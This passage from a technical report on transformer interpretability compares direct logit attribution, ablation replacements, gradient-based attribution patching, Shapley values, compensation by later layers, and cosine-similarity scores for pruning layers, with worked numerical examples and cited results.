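To test the score, they removed six heads at a time, choosing one set for its importance in catching attacks and another for its importance in correctly clearing benign prompts. For each set, they compared the combined score with Δ alone and with the contribution share alone. They measured performance with F1, which falls when the classifier misses attacks or raises false alarms.

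| Heads chosen for | Choice based on | Fall in F1 | Fewer attacks caught | Fewer benign prompts cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caught attacks | Combined score | 0.014 | 257 | −50 |
| Caught attacks | Logit push only | 0.009 | 161 | −32 |
| Caught attacks | Contribution only | 0.007 | 117 | −8 |
| Cleared benign prompts | Combined score | 0.009 | 138 | 9 |
| Cleared benign prompts | Logit push only | 0.015 | 273 | −47 |
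| Cleared benign prompts | Contribution only | 0.009 | 130 | 8 |

Bouger and colleagues conclude that the combined score finds the heads most critical to the decision. The results for caught attacks support this, although the classifier missed only 257 more of about 10,000 attacks. In the benign group, however, the logit push alone caused the largest fall in F1.

That result doesn't clearly favor the logit push either. Removing heads that help the classifier clear benign prompts should make it clear fewer of them. Removing the heads with the largest logit push made it clear 47 more, and F1 fell only because it missed 273 more attacks. Removing the heads chosen by the other two methods made it clear 9 and 8 fewer out of roughly 20,000, so none of the three methods found heads that the benign decisions depended on. The researchers also don't report the effect of removing six random heads, which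 would show how much of the damage comes from choosing the heads well. The test supports the claim that some high-scoring heads help detect attacks, but it doesn't show that the combined score is better in general.

The formula may be part of the problem. A longer update tends to raise both Δ and C, so the score can count size twice. ALTI also cuts scores off at zero, so a head whose update opposes its layer's total attention output gets an influence score of zero, however strongly it pushes the logits. Another weakness, which Bouger and colleagues point out, is that Δ applies the final layer's directions to early updates. They suggest adding a tuned lens.

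### Updates that only feed later layers

A component can have a direct effect only if it writes at the position where the model makes its prediction. McGrath and colleagues point out that an update at any other position can reach the prediction only through a later attention head, so its direct effect is exactly zero. In the puzzle about Mary and John, the model first processes the repetition at the second "John", and layers 7 and 8 move the result to the last position. The heads that detect the repetition therefore have no direct effect, although the model needs their output to choose the right name. McGrath and colleagues saw the same pattern in their 7-billion-parameter model, where early layers had large total effects when removed but almost no direct effect.

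Oskin's experiments show how much this can matter. Oskin split each layer into its MLP neurons and attention channels, 46,080 components in total, and looked for small sets that could produce a prediction alone. Each test kept one set active at the final position and zeroed every other component there. Keeping the eight components with the largest direct push reproduced the model's token on only 7% of predictions.

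A search that also added the components supplying those with a large direct push found a working set for each of 115 predictions. The median set had eight components, the same number as before. The 100% success rate was guaranteed, because the search checked each set against the known answer and excluded predictions for which it found no set. The 7% is more informative because it shows that the components with the largest direct push usually can't produce the answer without the components that supply them.

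*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) attributes the errors in a direct score to the final normalisation, later attention heads and later MLPs. A trained linear lens could in principle correct the first two but not the third, because an MLP may turn an update that seems unrelated to the answer into one that supports it. Even the correction for attention assumes fixed attention weights, but a head's update can also change where later heads attend.

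*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) tries to credit the earlier components that feed into later ones. It first calculates each component's direct push, then divides that credit among the earlier components in proportion to what each contributed, repeating the process until all the credit reaches the embeddings. The division becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, because the total it divides by is then close to zero. The method therefore limits how small that total can be, but as a result it no longer preserves the credit exactly.

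### Updates that later components erase

Direct attribution also treats an update as if it stayed in the stream until the end. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a head whose output mostly disappears. They studied GELU-4L, a four-layer model with eight heads per layer, and tracked how much of each head's output remained in the stream with the ratio

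(x · u) / ‖u‖²,

where x is the stream and u is the head's update. A ratio of 1 means that the update is fully present, and 0 means that nothing remains along its direction.

For head 2 in layer 0, the ratio stayed near 1 until the attention in layer 2, where it fell to 0.12. Six of the eight heads there wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 91% of the early head's output. To test whether these six heads were responding to that output, the researchers removed it from their value inputs. The ratio then stayed at 0.91, so most of the erasure depended on the heads receiving the early head's output.

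This can make direct attribution misleading. In one test, the model completed "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" with "bottom", and direct attribution credited the early head with favouring "bottom" over "top". But when the researchers replaced the head's input with unrelated text, its apparent push hardly changed, so the head wasn't using the prompt to find the answer. The same replacement strongly affected the other heads with high direct scores.

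The arithmetic of the attribution is still correct, because the erasing heads get an opposite share. Over a sample of ordinary text, they cancelled about 61% of the early head's apparent push on average, so the early head's share is misleading when interpreted without theirs. The four test prompts don't show how common this misreading is, because the researchers built them around tokens that the head's output already favoured. The researchers recommend averaging over prompts with different answers and replacing activations to measure indirect effects.

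More recent work suggests that partial erasure is common in larger models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the updates of different layers on about 100,000 tokens. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer's update tended to oppose the previous layer's, with an average cosine of about −0.2. This opposition was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers. Updates from layers further apart were mostly at right angles or pointed in similar directions. If two neighbouring updates have the same length, a cosine of −0.2 means the second removes about a fifth of the first, far less than in the GELU-4L example.

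Patrawala and colleagues then scaled one layer's update before the next layer received it. The next layer opposed a larger update more strongly and a smaller one less, which is good evidence that it responds to the update. Among the directions that carried the largest shares of the earlier update, it cancelled some almost completely and strengthened others by about half. The researchers suggest that one layer adds several possible features and the next removes the unsuitable ones, but they didn't test this explanation.

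They found no such pattern between neighbouring layers in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models. Much of the evidence on direct attribution comes from GPT-2, so the method may look more dependable than it would in a model such as Llama.

GPT-2's architecture still allows a lot of cancellation in the final logits. In Oskin's version, the pushes against the predicted token typically added up to twenty times the net push in its favour. Reaching 90% of the net total took a median of 53 components, starting with the largest positive push. Reaching 90% of the absolute total, which ignores signs, took 23,971. The number of components said to explain a prediction therefore means little unless we know which total was used.

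Removing the 128 components with the largest direct push changed nearly every prediction, while removing 128 at random changed at most 5%. But when Oskin removed the top 4, 16 or 64, the predicted token's logit fell by only 42% to 50% of the sum of their direct pushes, because the remaining components changed their own updates.

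## Removing a head or layer and measuring the damage

Ablation, which means removing a head or layer, can show how later layers use its update, because those layers recompute after the removal. A single ordinary run can't show this. Hinostroza and colleagues recommend ablation over cosine similarity for judging layers.

Anyone running an ablation has four things to choose:

- the component, which can be a neuron, a head, a sublayer or a whole layer;
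- what to put in place of its update;
- the texts or questions to run;
- the outcome to compare, such as accuracy, perplexity, the logit difference between two answers, or the divergence between the old and new output probabilities.

Ranking all the components this way takes a separate run over the data for each one, which means 5,120 runs for the attention heads in Llama-3.1-70B alone. Each of the four choices can also change the ranking.

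### What to put in the component's place

Zero ablation replaces the update from a head or layer with zeros. For a whole layer, this is the same as skipping it, because the residual stream passes through unchanged. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value, since there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for the model.

Suppose a head writes 11 along some direction when a sentence is positive and 9 when it is negative. The useful information is the difference of 2, but later layers have learned to expect a value of around 10. Here is what each kind of ablation would write for a positive sentence:

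| Replacement | Value written | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Also removes the constant that later layers expect |
| Mean over a dataset | 10 | Depends on the dataset |
| Resample: the head's output on an unrelated text | 9 or 11 | Noisy, and sometimes right by luck |
| Counterfactual: its output on a matched negative sentence | 9 | Reverses the signal as well as removing it |
| Optimal: the constant that leaves the lowest loss | Found by search | Needs an extra optimisation |

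Ahmad and colleagues put all of these on one scale, which they call the dose. If a component has the value a on a prompt and a′ on a matched prompt with the opposite answer, then replacing it with v gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a), where m is the midpoint of a and a′.

The original value has a dose of +1, the midpoint has a dose of 0, and the opposite answer's value has a dose of −1. For the positive sentence, zero ablation gives 2 × 10 / (9 − 11) = −10, which is ten times as far past the midpoint as the value from a real negative sentence. For the negative sentence, it gives +10, which exaggerates the correct signal. So zeroing this head could hurt the model on one kind of sentence and help it on the other, even though the head is equally informative about both. Mean ablation is close to neutral on average, but it can give a large dose on prompts where a and a′ are nearly equal.

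The replacement also affects the final normalisation. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, worked out the effect for a head that no later component reads. If S is the normalisation scale before the ablation and S′ the scale after it, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.2 of it, and removing the head shrinks the stream so that S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.2, or about +0.1, so removing a helpful head raises the right token's logit. Rushing and Nanda saw this when they zeroed a head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M. They also looked at another head in that layer, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. Zero ablation shrank the scale on all of these tokens, mean ablation on 99% and resample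 ablation on 91%. They advise researchers to avoid zero ablation or to hold the normalisation fixed.

Zero ablation can also make more components look necessary. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) tried to reduce a model to the parts one task needs, and had to keep more components under zero ablation than under mean ablation. A likely reason is that zeroing even an irrelevant component can give later layers inputs unlike any from training.

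The gentler replacements also have problems. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) notes that a counterfactual value still depends on the original prompt, so it may carry information that the ablation was supposed to remove. Resampling needs many repeats because the effect can vary substantially from one replacement to the next, as McGrath and colleagues found when they used replacements from 15 other prompts.

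The best replacement depends on the purpose of the test. An engineer who plans to delete a layer should skip it in the test, because the smaller model will skip it too. A researcher who wants to know what information a head carries should usually replace the head's output with its mean or with its output on a matched prompt.

### Which data and which outcome

A head or layer that matters on one dataset may matter much less on another. Hinostroza and colleagues report that removing layer 14 from OLMo cut accuracy by about 41% on a set of maths instructions but by only about 1% on a set of coding instructions. The effects of removal are more consistent when the task stays the same and only the source of the text changes. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed heads one at a time from a translation model and from BERT. For each model, they found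 a correlation above 0.5 between the effects on two test sets for the same task.

The choice of outcome measure matters because accuracy changes only when an answer changes. For example, a model might answer 100 test questions correctly, with the right answer leading by 6 logits on each. Removing component A cuts the lead to 1 logit on every question, so accuracy stays the same. Removing component B puts the right answer 0.1 logits behind on ten questions and leaves the other ninety unchanged, so accuracy falls by ten points. The average lead falls by 5 logits without A but by only about 0.6 without B, so A is far more important by logit difference, even though only removing B lowers accuracy.

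Perplexity averages over all the tokens in a text, so it can hide the loss of a skill that affects only a few of them. Divergence from the original output counts every change as damage, even one that corrects a mistake. Accuracy can hide changes too, because a model may gain as many right answers as it loses. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies of compressed models in which perplexity did not reflect failures on knowledge-heavy tasks, and accuracy stayed similar although many answers changed.

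### Accuracy-based relevance

Hinostroza and colleagues turn the drop in accuracy into a score that allows for guessing. If F is the full model's accuracy, R its accuracy after the removal and c the accuracy of random guessing, then

relevance = 1 − max(R − c, 0) / max(F − c, 0).

If a model scores 80% on four-choice questions, where chance is 25%, and 47% after a layer is removed, its margin above chance falls from 55 points to 22. The layer's relevance is 1 − 22/55 = 0.6, meaning that the model lost 60% of its above-chance accuracy. A relevance of 0 means that the removal made no difference, and a negative value means that it improved accuracy. For example, if accuracy rises to 85%, relevance is 1 − 60/55, or about −0.09. Relevance is capped at 1, the value for any removal that leaves the model at or below chance.

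If the full model scores at or below chance, the denominator is zero and the relevance is undefined. The model has no above-chance accuracy to lose, so the test can't show what any layer contributes.

When the full model's accuracy is just above chance, the relevance score is defined but unreliable. If accuracy falls from 27% to 26%, the formula gives a relevance of 0.5. On a test of 200 questions, that drop is only two answers, and the standard error of each accuracy is about three percentage points. It's therefore worth checking the full model's accuracy before interpreting a relevance score.

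### Estimating the damage from gradients

Gradients can be used to estimate the damage from removing each component, with only one forward and one backward pass over the data for all of them. The gradient g of the loss with respect to a component's update u gives the rate at which the loss changes as each entry of u changes. A Taylor score is based on the assumption that this rate stays constant as u shrinks to zero, so removing the update should change the loss by about −g · u. If u is (2, −1) and g is (−0.3, 0.1), then g · u is −0.7, and removal should raise the loss by about 0.7.

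Michel and colleagues scored each head by the average of |g · u| over many examples. The absolute value is there because a head's helpful and harmful effects on different examples could otherwise cancel out, but it also means that a head that mostly does harm can score as high as one that mostly helps.

Attribution patching applies the same idea to any replacement value:

change in outcome ≈ g · (replacement − original update).

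With zeros as the replacement and the loss as the outcome, this is the Taylor estimate again.

Both methods fail when the response is far from linear. Suppose a later component outputs its input, capped at 5. Its input is 10, and one head supplies 8 of that. A slight change in the head doesn't affect the output, so the gradient and the estimate are both zero. But removing the head reduces the input to 2, so the output falls from 5 to 2.

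*AtP* (2024) found a similar failure when a head already gives almost all its attention to one token, because small changes barely affect the attention weights. The method missed other components because their positive and negative effects nearly cancelled. The paper proposes recalculating the attention weights exactly and dropping random parts of the gradient calculation to break up the cancellation.

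*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) suggests scoring all heads with little compute, flagging the estimates that look unreliable, and correcting only those with a second-order term, which accounts for how the gradient changes as the activation changes. This should help where the response curves gently. It wouldn't help with the capped component, because its response is flat around 10, so the second-order term is zero as well as the gradient.

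### Checking the estimates in a 70-billion-parameter model

Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, compared attribution patching with activation patching in Llama-3.1-70B. The model had to complete abstract patterns of words, such as AAABAAA followed by B, where each letter stands for a word. The researchers scrambled the patterns in the prompts, then replaced each head's output, one head at a time, with its average output on intact prompts and measured how much more probable the right answer became. Attribution patching estimated the same increase from gradients.

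The two sets of effects had a Pearson correlation of 0.983 but a Spearman correlation of only 0.60. Pearson uses the sizes of the effects, so a few very large ones can dominate it. Spearman uses only the ranks, so swapping two heads with tiny effects costs as much as swapping two neighbouring heads at the top. Six invented heads show how far apart the two can be:

| Head | Measured effect | Estimated effect |
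|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Here Pearson is above 0.999, while Spearman is 0.43 because the last four heads are in reverse order. Llama's results probably have a similar explanation. The two methods shared 19 of their top 20 heads, 90% of their top 50 and 91% of their top 150, so most of the disagreement must be among the thousands of lower-ranked heads.

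Attribution patching is therefore a good way to find the heads that matter most for this task. It is less suited to finding the least important ones, which pruning requires. Each mistake may be small, but an engineer who removes hundreds of heads makes many at once. The check also covers only one model.

The same study tested whether two scores based on the geometry of a head's outputs identify heads that matter. The concept score was high if a head gave similar outputs for prompts with the same abstract pattern, even in a different language or question format. The brain score was high if the similarities between a head's outputs for different patterns matched those in EEG recordings of people doing the task. Pinier and colleagues zeroed the highest-scoring heads in 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing random heads.

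| Heads chosen by | Largest extra loss of accuracy, compared with random heads | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated effect on the answer | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Concept score | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Brain score | 12.8 points | 24.5% |

All three ways of choosing heads to remove changed the models' behaviour, but estimated effect was by far the best guide to which heads mattered. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing the 125 heads with the largest estimated effects (2.4% of the total) reduced accuracy from 71.5% to below the 25% expected from guessing. In the same model, removing heads with high brain scores did about as much damage as removing random heads.

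This doesn't test the cosine score, because both geometric scores compare a head's outputs on different prompts, whereas the cosine score compares a layer's input with its output on the same prompt. The random sets also weren't matched by layer, so part of the extra damage may come from where the chosen heads are in the network.

The researchers also ranked heads by how closely their attention followed a "novelty" pattern, attending to the one symbol that differs from the rest. Removing 800 heads that followed this pattern from Llama-3.1-70B left accuracy at 63.5%, while removing 800 random heads typically left it below 50%. A head can therefore attend to something that looks highly relevant without its output being necessary for the task.

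### Components that cover for each other

Removing components individually can make all of them look dispensable. Michel and colleagues removed the 96 encoder heads in their translation model one at a time, and only eight removals changed translation quality significantly, four of them for the better. But when they removed heads together from the whole model, quality began to fall sharply after about 20% of the heads were gone. In BERT, this happened after about 40%. The translation model's decoder also has heads that attend to the encoder's output, and these are more sensitive to removal, which may explain part of the difference.

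The order of removal mattered too. Ranking heads by the Taylor score worked better than ranking them by the damage measured when each was removed alone, even though the Taylor score only estimates that damage. Single removals measure the damage directly, but with every other head still in place, while a heavily pruned model is missing many.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed 38 of 48 encoder heads from another translation model, which lowered its score on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, by only 0.15 points. Their method learned which heads to remove during training, so the remaining heads could adapt. It removed heads with a recognisable linguistic role last.

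Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, trace the problem to the assumption that heads work independently. If two heads do the same job, removing either one does little damage, but removing both may severely harm the model.

When GPT-2 Small solves the puzzle about Mary and John, three heads normally copy the right name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three lowers the right name's lead of 2.57 logits by only 0.28, because eight backup heads make up for most of the loss. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

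Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in every measurement of the intact model, including its activation, gradient and ablation effect. They therefore measure each head's ablation effect twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the three main heads, and rank heads by how much the effect grows. This ranking put a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary single ablation and 50% for guessing. The figure fell to about 40% when they first removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so the method finds backups for the particular set of heads removed. It requires knowing the main heads in advance.

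Larger groups of heads can also share a function. Induction heads continue a repeated sequence by attending to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), removing the five clearest induction heads destroyed between 3.6% and 63.7% of this ability, depending on the model. In Pythia-2.8B, removing a wider group of 443 connected heads destroyed 97.1%, while removing the same number of other heads destroyed 2.9%. But removing another comparison set, which was matched by layer and shared half its heads with the group, destroyed 90.5%. The model clearly depends on heads in this group, but it may not depend on that exact set.

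*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) searched for sets of heads whose removal raised the probability of a chosen outcome above 0.5. It found 54 sets, including 50 with two or more heads in which no single head was enough alone. That result needs caution because the search guaranteed it by adding a second head only when no single head was enough. Restoring the heads is a better test. Across all 54 sets, models answered a median of 4 of 15 questions correctly with the heads removed, 5.5 with the best single head restored, and 8 with all of them restored.

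### Sharing the credit with Shapley values

Shapley values, which come from game theory, are one way to divide credit among components that depend on each other. A component's Shapley value is how much it contributes when added, averaged over every possible order of adding the components to an empty model. If two heads do the same job and either is enough, the first one added contributes everything and the second nothing, so each gets half the credit, whereas removing one head at a time would give both zero.

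In the toy network from the start of the report, component A always adds 1 to the third number. B adds 1 if C is absent and 6 if C is present, for an average of 3.5. C adds 5 if B is present and nothing otherwise, for an average of 2.5.

| Component | Direct effect | Total effect | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 6 | 3.5 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Sum | 7 | 12 | 7 |

Like the direct effects, the Shapley values add up to the true change of 7, but they also give B credit for what C does with B's output. They don't predict the loss of 6 from deleting B.

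Calculating exact values requires testing every combination of components, and GPT-2 Small's 144 heads have more than 10⁴³ combinations. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) used a pairwise approximation for the 704 heads of TinyLlama. On 500 school maths problems, the most important heads were mainly in layers 8 to 16 of 22. This approximation ignores effects that depend on three or more heads together, so it could miss a backup head that acts only after several others are removed.

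*Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) uses the same Shapley formula to measure how much each head helps a separate classifier make its predictions, rather than the effect of removing the head.

### Later layers that compensate

Rushing and Nanda measure compensation as the change in the logit minus the change in the removed head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 to the right token's logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3.

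When McGrath and colleagues removed a middle layer from their 7-billion-parameter model, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout caused this kind of recovery, because it could train a network to work with parts missing.

Rushing and Nanda also found compensation on ordinary text when they removed single heads, in several families of models. The compensation was usually partial, but it varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution. The change in normalisation alone made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, though they treat this figure as a rough guide. They argue that partial compensation seldom hides the most important heads, because a few heads matter far more than the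 rest. Heads of borderline importance are easier to misjudge.

Gupta and colleagues measured how much different parts of GPT-2 XL contributed to the compensation, using the puzzle about Mary and John. When they removed the ten heads that contributed most to retrieving the right name, the rest of the model offset 0.97 logits of the resulting drop. Heads that normally suppress the predicted name did so less, which accounted for 0.32 logits. The combined response of all the other heads and MLPs accounted for another 0.51, and normalisation accounted for the remainder.

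Ahmad and colleagues argue that apparent repair is only later components ceasing to oppose a signal that they already opposed in the intact model. They tested this by changing the strength of a signal in steps. A backup that switches on when the signal disappears should respond suddenly, while a component that always opposes the signal should respond in proportion. Of 81 later components in four models, 68 had reliable, roughly linear responses, and 52 of those opposed the signal. Lines fitted to the responses at three strengths also predicted those at two others fairly well.

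That is good evidence for standing opposition in the components they tested. But they chose components whose output weights favour or suppress words such as "true" and "false", and tested them mainly on one true-or-false task, so other components may behave differently. The 0.51 logits in GPT-2 XL could include both kinds of response, so that figure doesn't settle the question.

Under either explanation, a small total effect doesn't show that a component was doing little in the intact model.

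Compensation also makes it risky to compare models of different sizes. Gupta and colleagues removed enough retrieval heads from each of six Pythia models to take away 0.5 logits of direct contribution. The 410-million-parameter model recovered all of it and ended slightly better off, while the 12-billion-parameter model still lost about 0.38 logits. One reason is that the small model's suppressing heads normally suppress the right name by 1.1 logits, compared with only 0.2 in the large model, so they can make up more of the loss by suppressing less. The researchers saw the same trend in the OPT family.

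On this task, the effect of ablating a head is closer to its direct contribution in the larger models. Heads in a small model can look unimportant because the rest of the model compensates for their loss, so testing a compression method on a small model may underestimate the damage to a larger one. When Gupta and colleagues stored the weights of ten retrieval heads in the smallest Pythia model at low precision, those heads lost 1.70 logits of direct contribution, but the correct name's lead fell by only 0.54.

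## Scoring a layer by cosine similarity, and what the geometry leaves out

Unlike ablation, the cosine score covers every layer in a single run and needs no questions with known answers. That makes it popular for depth pruning (deleting whole layers to make a model smaller). Researchers also apply it to sublayers. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), for example, uses it to choose up to 16 attention sublayers to remove.

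### Computing the score

Let xₜ be the residual stream at token t when it enters a layer, and yₜ the stream when it leaves. The layer's score is

1 − average over tokens of (xₜ · yₜ) / (‖xₜ‖ ‖yₜ‖).

The score is 0 if the layer leaves every vector's direction unchanged, and 2 if it reverses every vector. The earlier example with a cosine of 0.92 scores 0.08.

To compute the score, a researcher runs the model on a calibration set, which is a sample of text, and records the residual stream before the first layer and after every layer. One layer's output is the next layer's input, so for an 80-layer model the researcher stores 81 vectors per token. The researcher then computes only one cosine per token for each layer.

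Many of the cosines are very close to 1, so the number format can affect the score. The 16-bit format bfloat16, which many models use, has no values between about 0.996 and 1, so a cosine of 0.9998 rounds to 1 and the score becomes 0. Another 16-bit format, float16, can't hold values above about 65,500. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) notes that some values in Gemma 3 exceed this limit and become infinities. Running the model in bfloat16 and computing the cosines in 32 bits avoids both problems.

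### Deleting the layers with the lowest scores

Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, gave the score the name Block Influence. They computed it on PG19, a collection of books, ranked the layers once and deleted the lowest, a procedure known as one-shot pruning. These are the results of removing about a quarter of each model's parameters, with no further training:

| Model | Average of 13 tests | MMLU (exam questions) | XSum (writing summaries) |
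|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47.8 → 41.2 | 45.4 → 44.0 | 19.4 → 0.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 55.1 → 50.5 | 55.0 → 54.7 | 23.5 → 17.6 |
| Baichuan2 7B | 57.7 → 49.1 | 53.9 → 45.8 | 20.8 → 0.04 |
| Baichuan2 13B | 62.3 → 54.4 | 59.5 → 52.1 | 25.0 → 15.1 |

The pruned Llama 2 7B kept 86% of its average performance, compared with 69% to 80% for three other pruning methods. (For the pruned Llama 2 13B, the paper's introduction gives an MMLU score of 52.2, lower than the 54.7 in its results.)

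The results vary widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Both 7B models almost completely lost the ability to write summaries. Men and colleagues suspect that errors accumulate when a model has to write many words, while a multiple-choice question needs only one answer. They also pruned a version of Llama 2 7B with weights stored at low precision. Removing nine of its 32 layers barely changed its MMLU score, which went from 43.2 to 43.4, but its perplexity rose from 8.0 to 40.8, meaning it became much worse at predicting ordinary text.

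Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, looked for a block of n consecutive layers to delete. They compared the stream entering the block with the stream leaving it, and measured the angle between them:

angular distance = (1/π) × arccos(cosine similarity).

The angular distance is 0 for the same direction and 1 for opposite directions. When each value comes from one layer and one token, it gives the same ranking as the cosine score. For example, a cosine score of 0.005 corresponds to an angle of 5.7 degrees and an angular distance of 0.03. The researchers used only the last token of each text because it is the only one whose vector can depend on the whole text.

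Measuring across the whole block matters because scores for single layers can't show whether small turns add up or cancel. Suppose ten updates are each a tenth as long as the original stream and at a right angle to it. None of them turns the stream by more than 5.7 degrees. Together they turn it by 17.5 degrees if they are also at right angles to one another, and by 45 degrees if they all point the same way. If they cancel in pairs, the stream ends where it began.

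After deleting the block with the smallest distance, Gromov and colleagues repaired the model with a little fine-tuning on web text, which they call healing. Accuracy on MMLU stayed fairly flat as they deleted more layers, then dropped abruptly to the level of guessing. It dropped after they had deleted about 45% to 55% of the layers in the Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models. But Llama 2 70B got worse at school maths problems and common-sense sentence completion as soon as they deleted any layers.

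They also tried deleting the deepest layers, except the very last, without computing a score. On Llama 2 70B, this did much worse than choosing layers by angular distance before healing, but almost as well after it. Angular distance therefore helps predict the immediate damage, but an engineer who plans to fine-tune anyway gains little from computing it.

He, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in Transformers?*, scored whole layers, MLPs and attention sublayers separately. For a sublayer, they compared the stream before and after it, and did not look at the update alone. The table shows average accuracy on eight tests after they removed the eight lowest-scoring units of one kind:

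| Removed | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.2 | 70.3 | 73.9 |
| 8 whole layers | 60.7 | 58.6 | 67.7 |
| 8 MLPs | 61.9 | 53.4 | 72.5 |
| 8 attention sublayers | 68.1 | 69.8 | 73.7 |

Removing attention sublayers did by far the least damage. Large models' scores dropped only slightly when half of them were removed. Llama 3 70B's average on four tests fell from 75.1 to 73.3. In Llama 3 8B, removing half cut the average from 67.6 to 55.4 and the MMLU score from 65.5 to 38.2.

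### The case for the score

If a layer adds nothing to the stream on any input, its output equals its input, its score is 0, and deleting it changes nothing. Gromov and colleagues extend this reasoning to layers that add very little. If a layer's output is close to its input, the next layer receives nearly the same vector after the deletion and should produce nearly the same update. They also expect deletions to do less harm late in the stack, because fewer layers remain to pass on the change.

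There is evidence that the score works to some extent. Men and colleagues found that removing layers with higher scores tended to raise perplexity more. Deleting layers by score also did better overall than deleting them from the front, from the back or by relative norm, although relative norm came close.

The results of He and colleagues also support the score. Attention sublayers scored lower than MLPs, and removing them did less damage. When the researchers ranked both kinds in one list, the first 14 deletions in Mistral 7B and the first 18 in Llama 2 13B were all attention sublayers. At high pruning rates, deleting from the combined list worked better than removing only one kind. Llama 2 13B kept 90% of its MMLU performance after losing 31 of its 80 sublayers.

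The score is also stable across different kinds of text. He et al. plotted the scores for four calibration sets: web text, general instructions, code and maths. The deeper layers, apart from the last ones, scored low on all four. An engineer can therefore compute the score on whatever text is available and expect a similar ranking.

But a stable score is an advantage only if how much each layer matters is stable too. Hinostroza and colleagues found that one layer in OLMo mattered far more for maths instructions than for coding instructions, and a score that barely changes between datasets can't reflect a difference that large.

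The ranking varies more between model families. *Why Attention Patterns Exist* (2026) applied ShortGPT's method to Llama 3.1 8B, and all nine deleted layers fell between layers 20 and 29. For Qwen2.5 7B, the list of 11 deleted layers ran from layer 4 to layer 20, but the list of 12 started at layer 11. One-shot ranking can't produce both lists, because the longer one should include every layer in the shorter one, so at least one must come from a different setting or contain an error. Gromov and colleagues also found Qwen unusual, with patches of high similarity among its early layers.

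### Splitting an update into two parts

The score's weaknesses follow from its formula. Any update can be split into a part along the incoming stream and a part at a right angle to it. Let the first part be a times as long as the stream, with a negative if it points backwards, and let the second be b times as long. If the incoming stream has length 1, the outgoing stream measures 1 + a along the old direction and b across it. Its length is √((1 + a)² + b²), so

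score = 1 − (1 + a) / √((1 + a)² + b²).

When a and b are both small, this is approximately b²/2. The part along the stream has almost disappeared from the result, and the part across it appears as a square, so halving b cuts the score to a quarter. Four small cases show the consequences:

| What the layer does | Before | After | Cosine score | Relative norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds something new | (10, 0) | (10, 1) | 0.005 | 0.10 |
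| Adds the same to a stream twice as long | (20, 0) | (20, 1) | 0.0012 | 0.05 |
| Doubles the stream | (10, 0) | (20, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Reverses the small entry | (100, 1) | (100, −1) | 0.0002 | 0.02 |

In the first row, a is 0 and b is 0.1, while in the third, a is 1 and b is 0. A layer that doubles every vector it receives gets a score of 0, the same as a layer that does nothing, so a score of 0 doesn't guarantee that the layer is safe to delete.

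The effect of the doubling depends on what follows. The next sublayer normalises its input, so it makes the same update whether the stream is (10, 0) or (20, 0). If that update is (0, 10), the first stream becomes (10, 10), a turn of 45 degrees, while the second becomes (20, 10), a turn of about 27 degrees. Deleting the layer that doubles the stream therefore gives every later update more weight. If no sublayer follows the doubling, the final normalisation removes it and the prediction stays the same.

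### Equal updates with unequal scores

The second row of the table matters most in practice because the stream grows as it passes through a model. Suppose the embedding and 80 updates all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The final stream is their sum, and each of the 81 vectors has an equal share in it.

Their cosine scores are very different. Before the kth update, the stream has length √k, so b is 1/√k and the score is 1 − √(k/(k + 1)). The first update scores 0.293, the tenth 0.047 and the eightieth 0.006. Adding the same 80 vectors in the opposite order would produce the same final stream, but the update that scored lowest would score highest.

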